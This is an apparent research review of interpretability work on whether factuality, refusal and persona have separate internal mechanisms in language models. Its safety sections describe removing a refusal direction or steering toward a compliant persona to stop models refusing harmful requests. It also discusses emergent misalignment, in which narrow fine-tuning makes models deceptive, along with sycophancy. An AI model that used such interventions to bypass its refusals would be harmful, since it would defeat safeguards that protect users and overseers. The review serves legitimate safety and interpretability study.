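# Whether distinct internal representations govern factuality, safety and persona in language models

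## What it means for an internal representation to govern a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions, decline some requests and keep a recognisable manner. This report concerns three properties of such models. Factuality is how accurate a model's answers are. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is recognising and declining harmful requests. Persona is the character, including its traits and manner, that the model's output expresses.

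Factuality, safety and persona can vary separately in a model's behaviour. For example, a model can give a correct date and then help with a request it should have refused, or refuse reliably and still invent a reference. This does not establish that they have separate mechanisms inside the model, because one mechanism could drive several behaviours that look unalike, and several mechanisms could produce what looks like one behaviour. Researchers investigate this by recording a model's internal activity, altering that activity while the model runs, and measuring how the output changes. The calculations are mostly simple, but it is easy to overstate what the results show.

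### The residual stream, and two operations on it

Current language models are almost all transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token, and every layer adds to it. An attention block adds information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block (MLP) adds the result of a computation on that position alone. In the notation of Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, with normalisation left out, one layer does this:

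x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. These vectors contain thousands of numbers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position, and Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers at each position.

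Much of the research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system for turning words into vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The most common way to find a direction is the difference in means. Researchers average the activations for texts with a property and for texts without it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. This method yields the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, and a persona vector from responses that show or suppress a character trait.

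Suppose, for example, that an activation has two numbers instead of 4,096, and that activations average (4, 5) on true statements and (1, 1) on false ones. The difference between these averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product h·v measures how strongly an activation h expresses this direction. For h = (2, 1), it is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv. With h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 3, the result is (3.8, 3.4), and the component along v rises from 2 to 5. Projection, also known as ablation, removes the component along v, giving h − (h·v)v. In the same example, the result is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the component along v falls to 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Neither operation changes the part of h perpendicular to v.

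Steering and projection have different effects on a collection of texts. Another text's activation, (−1, 2), has a component of 1 along v. Steering raises the two components from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4, so they still differ by 1. Projection sets both to zero, so later layers receive no difference between the texts along v. To remove several directions at once, an experimenter stacks k perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix V and computes h − VVᵀh.

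A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. A linear probe uses a weight vector w to give each activation h the score w·h. Researchers often judge it by its AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is guessing). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, called latents. Each latent has its own direction, which an experimenter can steer along or project out. Researchers have to work out what a latent represents after training the SAE, whereas they choose the concept in advance when they compute a difference in means.

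### Reading, changing and needing

Saying that a representation governs a behaviour can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that someone can read the property from the model's activations. A probe that works on new examples is enough evidence for this claim, but it shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

A stronger claim is that changing the representation changes the behaviour, and steering is the usual test. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour this way, since a large enough intervention can produce activations that no ordinary text would.

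To show that a behaviour needs a representation, an experimenter has to remove the representation and see the behaviour fail. Projection comes closest to this test, but its negative results are hard to interpret. If a model still refuses after a direction is removed, the direction may have played no part in refusal, or it may normally play a part and another mechanism may have produced the refusals instead. Later layers can also restore the removed component, so the experimenter has to project at every layer or check that the component stays absent.

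### Why a good probe need not give control

The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it, as the two-number example shows. Suppose the activations within each class have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 16 along the second. The difference in means still points along (3, 4), but a good classifier gives less weight to the noisier second coordinate. The Fisher discriminant, a standard choice, divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance, which gives (3, 0.25), a direction close to the first axis. If the classes are normally distributed, this probe has an AUROC of about 0.99, compared with only 0.86 for the difference in means. But the class averages differ more along the second coordinate, and moving the activations along (3, 0.25) barely changes that coordinate.

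Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well different directions work for probing and steering in three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a family of directions ranging from a covariance-adjusted discriminant to the plain difference in means, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But the difference in means steered better. The best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers over false ones only 21 to 64 per cent as far.

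The order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, but the size of the gap is less reliable. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and an intermediate direction beat it by 27 to 56 per cent. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering.

Layers show a similar split. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied three models that accept text, audio and images, with emotion as the concept. They located the layer where a probe read emotion best and the layer where adding an emotion direction most changed the generated text:

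| Model | Layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Steering Qwen toward joy at layer 27, the layer where joy was read most accurately, raised the measured probability of joy by 0.02, no more than steering in a random direction did. Layer 27 is the model's last, as the numbering starts at zero. One possible explanation is that the word for the emotion typically entered the model's fifty likeliest tokens at layer 23, so steering at layer 27 may come after the choice of words.

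Wang and colleagues put the gap between good and bad placement at about 26-fold, but this overstates the effect of placement because it compares steering at four layers at once with steering at one. Comparing single layers reduces the gap to about sevenfold, and the 95 per cent interval for the better layer then just includes zero. Readability was also of some use as a guide, correlating with steering effect across layers at 0.36 to 0.55. Steering MiniCPM toward joy at four layers had no measurable effect. The layer result is solid enough to serve as a warning, but the evidence for it covers only emotion.

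Evidence suggests that the layers where a behaviour is easiest to detect are often, but not always, different from the layers where steering changes it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with probe weights at a single layer, chosen because probes worked well there, changed the activations at that layer, but the effect faded within a few layers and behaviour stayed the same. Steering across a range of layers did change the output. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) found that the size of the gap depends on how the activations are read. When they are averaged over the response, the layers that best separate a behaviour from its opposite are mostly at or near the best layers for steering. When they come from the last token alone, the two are much further apart. In a Qwen model, the layers that best separated hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from their opposites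 were 24 to 30, while the best layers for steering were 14 to 18.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that the best layers for probing and steering differed in one diffusion language model but coincided in another. Diffusion language models generate text by gradually restoring corrupted tokens instead of writing from left to right. The two models share an architecture but have different training objectives. In the first, probing peaked at layer 8, while steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In the second, both worked best at layers 8 to 10, where steering produced a swing of 90.8 percentage points, compared with 38.8 at layers 5 to 7. The split may therefore depend on how developers train a model, so experimenters have to measure it for each model.

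### Four possible answers

Language models could represent factuality, safety and persona in four ways. A single mechanism might govern all three, so that "truthful", "safe" and "in character" describe the same underlying quantity. Each behaviour might instead have its own mechanism, with no interaction between them. The three might share a component, such as a general representation of being a good assistant, while each also depends on a component specific to it. Or the mechanisms might be separate, but with the output of one affecting another later in the computation.

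Each answer implies a prediction about an experiment in which someone changes each of the three representations in turn and measures all three behaviours each time.

| Answer | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One mechanism | All three behaviours move together, whichever representation the experimenter changes |
| Separate mechanisms | Only the matching behaviour moves, in all three experiments |
| Shared part with specific remainders | Changing the shared part moves all three; changing a remainder moves only its own behaviour |
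| Separate parts, causally coupled | A change upstream moves the behaviour downstream as well, often not the reverse; blocking the link undoes the spill-over |

Most published experiments alter one representation and measure one or two behaviours, which covers only part of this scheme. For instance, if changing a persona direction reduces refusals, the result rules out full separation but fits every other possibility in the table. Only the reverse experiment and the blocking experiment can narrow these possibilities further.

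Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries and settled on the double dissociation, in which damage to one brain area impairs task 1 but spares task 2, and damage to another does the opposite. Partial damage can impair both tasks to different degrees, so the impairments have to be compared explicitly. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) removed candidate mechanisms from language-model features one at a time. It required the drop on the matching measure to exceed the drops on the others, and did not count a general decline as specific. One of its 300 pairwise tests passed.

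Even a crossed pattern of deficits is not decisive evidence of separate mechanisms. As *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) recounts, Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a small network with no separate modules can produce crossed deficits. Varying the strength of the intervention guards against this error to some extent. If refusals collapse while accuracy stays flat over a wide range of strengths, separate mechanisms are the more natural explanation. If the two diverge at only one strength, they may just differ in how much damage it takes to impair them.

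### Why a low cosine does not establish independence

Many papers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when perpendicular and −1 when opposite. A value near zero does not prove that two mechanisms are separate.

Steering along one direction can switch off the effect of another, even if the two are perpendicular. If r and v are perpendicular, projecting out v leaves the component along r unchanged, because r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x. But this identity holds only at the layer of the intervention, and every later layer applies a non-linear function to the whole vector. Suppose the first coordinate of a two-number activation carries a signal to refuse, the second carries a compliant persona, and a later layer computes the strength of the refusal as the first minus the second, or zero if that is negative. The activation (2, 0) gives a refusal of strength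 2. Steering by 3 along the second coordinate changes the activation to (2, 3), which gives a refusal of strength 0, even though the refusal signal is still 2 and a probe would still find it.

Zhong and Li found a cosine of −0.18 between a compliant-persona direction and the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, so moving one unit along the persona direction lowers the refusal component by only 0.18. Steering along the persona direction nevertheless cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent. The cosine of −0.18 is also more than ten times the typical chance value in magnitude, since cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.016.

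Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether perpendicular directions act independently. They searched for a direction that controls refusal and is exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means refusal direction, then projected out each in turn and tracked the other across layers. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, under which removing either direction must leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. This is a better test than a single cosine, and the same paper found pairs of directions that come close to passing it. But it measures representations, not behaviour, so two directions could pass and still affect the same decision, as the two coordinates in the example above would if the later layer wrote its answer to a different direction.

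High cosines between directions also need careful interpretation, because steering along one direction necessarily shifts the activation along the other, whatever the mechanisms are. To separate what the two directions share from what is specific to each, an experimenter would have to subtract the overlap and then test what is left of each direction.

### Controls

Any sufficiently large disturbance changes a model's behaviour, so the basic control for an intervention is a random direction of the same size or, for a projection that removes k directions, a random subspace of rank k. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward a direction for "unknown", meaning questions that the model fails to answer correctly, and looked at wrong answers for which the right one had appeared among repeated attempts. Steering corrected 11 per cent of these errors in Llama and 3 per cent in Gemma, while a random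 direction with the same side effect corrected 6 and 9 per cent. Without this control, the Llama result could be mistaken for the recovery of a buried fact. Steering affected abstention much more than random directions did. Among answers that varied from one attempt to the next, it raised the share of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 points in the three models, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for random directions.

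Projecting out a random direction is a rather lenient control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so projecting it out removes almost nothing. When Zhong and Li steered Llama toward the compliant persona and then projected that persona out two layers later, refusals recovered to 85.9 per cent, whereas projecting out a random direction at the same layer left them at 1.6 per cent. This rules out the possibility that any projection would have restored refusals. A harder test would project out another meaningful direction that accounts for as much of the activation as the persona does.

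Sadeghi and Becker matched interventions on their side effects, which is stricter than matching on length. On neutral text, they computed the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the model's next-token predictions with and without the intervention. They acknowledge that interventions that disturb predictions equally on neutral text may not do so on the task.

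Coherence checks are also needed because a model that produces gibberish no longer refuses, answers correctly or keeps its character, which would look like strong evidence that a single mechanism governs all three. Zhong and Li classed 42.2 per cent of Llama's responses under persona steering as bypasses (real compliance) and 56.2 per cent as degenerate (incoherent or only partly leaking harmful content). An automatic judge of harmfulness gave the same responses an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score alone would have suggested a largely safe model, and the refusal rate alone a fully compliant one. Checks of general ability serve the same purpose. Wang and colleagues, for example, reported that steering toward joy barely changed accuracy on school mathematics problems.

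### Emergent misalignment

Experimenters can also intervene by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. One result of fine-tuning, emergent misalignment, bears on all three behaviours. It is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The term comes from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on programming tasks in 2025. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the assistant in their data always writes insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The fine-tuned models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code.

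That work also included a control dataset that put the vulnerable code in an educational setting. In an example that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces, the user explains that they are validating a security scanner, and a note states that the code will contain vulnerabilities on purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this framing removed most of the effect, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code needs explaining, rather than the code itself. The same paper cautions that the educational framing reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. It also cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) became misaligned consistently across random seeds.

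Training a model on insecure code damages several kinds of behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose on all six of its benchmarks. The increase was 23.1 percentage points on deception and 19.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. The training had therefore made the model less truthful about subjects other than code.

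When fine-tuning changes several behaviours together, a single mechanism may govern them all, their mechanisms may share a part, or a change of persona may affect truthfulness. The behaviours may also have separate mechanisms, because fine-tuning can adjust parameters throughout the network and could have altered several mechanisms at once. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to hold one representation fixed during fine-tuning and see which behaviours still change.

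## Factuality: recalling knowledge, representing truth and answering truthfully

An experimenter who wants to hold a model's factuality fixed while other things change has to decide which representation to hold fixed. A correct answer may depend on recalling a fact about a subject, representing a statement as true, detecting that the fact is missing, and saying what the model represents as true. A model can succeed at any of these while failing at another.

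### Four abilities that come apart

Researchers understand recall best. When a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of", its early layers build information about Obama at the tokens of his name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the end of the prompt, and later layers extract the attribute that fits the sentence. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Chicago". The model has recalled a real association, since Obama lived and worked in Chicago, but the answer is false because he was born in Honolulu.

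A model can also represent a statement as true without recalling it from memory. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on equations such as 37 + 15 = 52, which a model generally has to work out. The probes distinguished correct one-step sums from incorrect ones, but only in later layers than those where probes for facts about cities succeeded.

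A model can signal the limits of its knowledge by showing low confidence, or declining to answer, when its answer would be wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters consistently answered correctly, then put the same questions in equivalent prompts that led to wrong answers. Errors made with high certainty, despite the model having the knowledge, occurred at rates of 9 to 43 per cent, so the models' confidence gave no warning of these errors.

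Models sometimes don't say what they represent as true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected cases in which a model answered a science question, then switched its answer after reading that a user with a doctorate preferred another option. The switch alone does not show insincerity, since the claimed expertise may have changed the model's assessment. Role-play is a clearer example. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that when models were prompted to play historical figures, they asserted outdated beliefs but the readings of truth probes changed little.

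### How to build a truth probe

The usual method comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). They used templates to write thousands of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers, and they negated many of them. To find where to read the activations, they ran LLaMA-2-13B on a true and a false version of the same prompt and copied activations from one run into the other, one position and layer at a time. Copying the activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, changed whether the model then labelled the statement true or false, so they read the activations there, at layer 15.

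The probe, θ, is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. To classify statements like those in the training set, Marks and Tegmark also adjusted θ for the covariance of the activations, as the Fisher discriminant does.

Such a probe might detect likely text instead of true text. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. Adding "not" made the correlation negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings, and these did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood diverged. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, however, classified more than 95 per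 cent of the translations correctly in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, which likelihood alone does not explain.

Marks and Tegmark then added the direction θ to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model mislabels the statement as confidently as it would label a genuine example. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false to true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression classified statements about as well but scored 0.33 and 0.52. Sadeghi and Becker later measured this gap between how well a direction classifies statements and how well it steers the model.

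However, the causal evidence is weaker than those scores suggest. The direction derived from text that was merely likely scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it predicted truth poorly. The test used translations, where truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95, so a shift in likelihood could account for much of the effect. Marks and Tegmark also used only uncontroversial statements, so their probes cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

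### How far truth directions generalise

Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4. But when tested on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, it almost always ranked false ones above true ones (AUROC near 0), so it was detecting something closer to an association between city and country than to truth. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who probed only an early layer would have wrongly concluded that the model has no general representation of truth.

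Probes can also transfer poorly to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested statements about whether a list contained a given number of cities in a country. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction. Transfer between subjects could still be very good, with a probe trained on one-step sums averaging 0.96 on the simple city statements at layer 25.

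Truth directions can also change with the wording around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a study of agents that operate web pages, likewise found that the effect of steering along a hallucination direction depended on the prompt format.

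In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared truth vectors for the same statement with and without a supporting passage. In four models, the two vectors were roughly perpendicular in early layers and became more aligned in the middle layers, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it. The study's prompts told the model which position to argue for, so the vectors may partly encode that instruction.

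Ying and colleagues suggest that these results are mixed because a model has some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one or a few. They tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these domains transferred well to the others but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55). The probes also failed when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against the user's expectations. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

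Ying and colleagues could predict which probes would transfer, but not from the ordinary cosine, because activations vary greatly along some directions and hardly at all along others. They weighted the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Suppose that two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and that activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, which makes the probes look like opposites. Weighting each coordinate by its variance gives a cosine of (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98. The probes differ only on a coordinate that barely changes, so they rank most statements the same way. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variance in transfer, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Earlier findings that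 truth directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular are therefore weak evidence that the tasks have nothing in common.

Chat training also changes how well a truth direction generalizes. Factual probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

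### Steering toward truthful answers

If a model represents the truth but states a falsehood, steering might close the gap. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried this on individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They trained one probe per head on questions and answers from TruthfulQA, and the best head classified 83.3 per cent of the answers correctly. They then chose the 48 most accurate heads and, at every token the model generated, added a shift to each head's output before it joined the residual stream:

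shift = α · σ · θ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is the strength of the intervention. The method uses the difference in means for θ, which raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent. The probe's own weights gave 34.8 per cent and random directions gave 31.2. The best values of α were 15 to 20, which shift a head's activations well outside their normal range, so the usual caution about large interventions applies.

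The effect was larger on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, where truthful answers rose from 32.7 to 66.6 per cent. A model can score high on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment", but dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score suggests that about 98 per cent of Alpaca's steered answers were informative. The same calculation suggests that steering reduced the share of informative answers from about 93 to 84 per cent in Vicuna, another chat model. Alpaca's multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 27.8 to 31.9 per cent, so steering may have changed how the model answers more than which answer it assigns the highest probability.

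Li and colleagues also reported that the probe was 40 points more accurate than the model's generated answers, and took this as a sign that the model represents more truth than it states. The comparison is uneven because the model had to produce its own answers, while the probe only had to judge supplied ones, a task on which guessing scores 50 per cent.

Later work found that the method does not carry over easily to other models. *REAL* (2025) reports that the method failed on Qwen and Llama-3.1, probably because groups of heads in these models share some of their computation. A different way of choosing the heads raised truthfulness in Qwen2.5-7B from 57.5 to 80.6 per cent. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models of up to 7 billion parameters on trivia questions and corrected no wrong answers at any of six steering strengths. However, they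 intervened at only one layer and one position, and six of the seven models had not been trained as assistants.

Steering can also be expected to correct few errors because it can help only if the model already has the answer. A direction that separates true from false does not contain the name of Greenland's national animal. Consistent with this, Simhi and colleagues found that steering reduced errors by up to 22 per cent where the model had the knowledge and by less than 8 per cent where it did not. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on factual questions, most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, mainly where the model already favoured it. The general truth direction reduced that preference. A probe that covers every domain may therefore combine several directions without corresponding to anything the model uses to answer.

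When a model answers from a supplied document, faithfulness to the document is a separate standard from correctness, because a faithful answer can still be wrong. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering models to rely on the context improved accuracy when the context contained updated facts, but reduced it when the context was a distraction. Huang's (2026) review of 116 works, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, accordingly recommends separately measuring faithfulness, correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered. The effect of truthfulness steering on refusals also needs to be measured separately.

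### Do internal states reflect truth or recall?

Cheang and colleagues argue that probes for hallucination mostly detect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, whether or not the result is true. They turned facts from the database Wikidata into 12,293 unfinished sentences and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete them. For each completion, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

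Inside the model, associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers. By layer 25, both groups' activations at the end of the prompt had spread out, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 between examples. Unassociated hallucinations stayed closer together, at about 0.5, and formed a visibly separate cluster. The threshold guarantees some of the resemblance between associated hallucinations and correct answers, because it counts an error as associated only if it depends strongly on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results, but they also found the resemblance when they corrupted activations at the subject and at the end of the prompt, which they had not used to sort the answers.

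The same division appeared when they tried to detect LLaMA's errors. The values below are AUROCs for separating each kind of hallucination from correct answers:

| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row, which uses only Wikipedia page views, suggests that much of the probe's success on unassociated hallucinations could come from recognising obscure subjects. This method fails for associated hallucinations because they tend to concern well-known subjects. They made up 14 per cent of answers about the most popular subjects and 1 per cent of answers about the least popular.

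Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned LaMA to refuse one kind of question while keeping its correct answers. After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model refused 82 per cent of new examples of that kind, but only 28 per cent of associated ones and 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. With 200 test examples in each group, the last two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the training did not teach the model to pick out associated hallucinations. After training on associated hallucinations, the model refused only 33 per cent of new examples of that kind and 23.5 per cent of unassociated ones.

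This is good evidence against using such probes as general error detectors, but it does not rule out a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark read activations after a complete statement, which is true or false, whereas Cheang and colleagues read them from an unfinished sentence, which is neither. Marks and Tegmark also explicitly excluded correct question answering from what they meant by truth. The result for associated hallucinations, 0.69, is still well above chance. That signal may reflect truth, or the probe may have learned which types of question the model tends to get wrong.

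A direct test would be to complete the sentence with each city and apply a truth probe at the full stop. If the probe scored "Barack Obama was born in the city of Honolulu" above the version with "Chicago", the model would represent the correct fact even though recall had produced the wrong one. If "Chicago" scored higher, the model might represent a falsehood as true. That is compatible with a truth direction, which can reflect only the model's own assessment. The result would count against a truth direction if the probe's scores also failed to match the model's answers when it was asked whether each statement was true.

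## Safety: recognising harm and refusing

Declining a harmful request seems to involve two steps, recognising the harm and refusing. A model may answer a harmful question because it fails to recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. It may also refuse a harmless question such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about a trading strategy. Early research on refusal did not distinguish the two steps, but later work did.

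### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each layer, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at each chat-template token after the instruction, where fixed text marks the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Each layer and token position gave one candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal, both when added and when projected out, while otherwise changing the model little.

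Arditi and colleagues concluded that a direction in the models' activations was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. It barely changed scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the drop in refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

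Their own results suggest that "necessary" is too strong, because Llama-2 models could apparently still refuse with the direction removed. In a second test, these models ran with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that contained explicit safety guidelines. Without the direction, they gave harmful answers to only 4 to 23 per cent of requests, compared with 78 to 84 per cent for Qwen models.

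Even so, later research built on this result. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, calls it the geometric basis for later defences and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's refusals), and notes that the original evidence came from English.

A larger problem is that it is unclear what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and accepted nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference in means could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need harmful requests that the models accept or harmless ones that they refuse.

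### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they collected harmful requests that it accepted and harmless requests that it refused, typically because they contained words such as "kill" or "strangle". They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction. The models refused less often without the template tokens that follow the instruction, which suggested that the refusal forms as the model processes those tokens.

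At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests (μ₁) and for accepted harmless requests (μ₂). They then scored each mismatched request by which average its activation h resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

A positive score places the request with the refused harmful ones. The mismatched requests changed sides between the two positions:

| Request | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the template |
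|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

On average, activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the chat template grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama-2, the second pattern appeared only in later layers. The last instruction token was the only position tested around the end of the prompt where harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused both grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

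So far, this shows only that harmfulness and refusal can be read separately. To test their effects, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama-3 refused 94 per cent of these requests with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Since both directions can produce refusals, an ordinary reply does not show whether the model's judgement of the request has changed.

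The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. An increase in perceived harm should now push the model towards "Certainly", whereas a push towards refusing should favour "No". The typical results were:

| Request | Answer without steering | After changing harmfulness | After changing refusal |
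|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (direction added) | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful (direction subtracted) | Certainly | No | Certainly |

Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests also tended to produce "Certainly". Weakening refusal is unlikely to make a harmless request seem dangerous, so this direction probably promotes or suppresses the words used in refusals.

Harmfulness and refusal dissociate in one direction. Changing the refusal representation alters the model's reply but mostly leaves its judgement of harm alone, whereas changing the harmfulness representation alters that judgement and can also change whether the model refuses. In terms of the four possible answers, the two look like separate parts with a causal link from harmfulness to refusal.

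The added question does not fully isolate the model's judgement of harm. If adding the refusal direction made a request seem more harmful and also promoted the word "No", the two effects could cancel. Zhao and colleagues also applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but the refusal direction to the whole prompt. In their appendix, they made a fairer comparison by restricting the refusal direction to the instruction tokens. In Qwen2, this had almost no effect on answers about harmful requests. That supports their interpretation, though they had to adapt the question's wording to each model because some models answered the original request instead.

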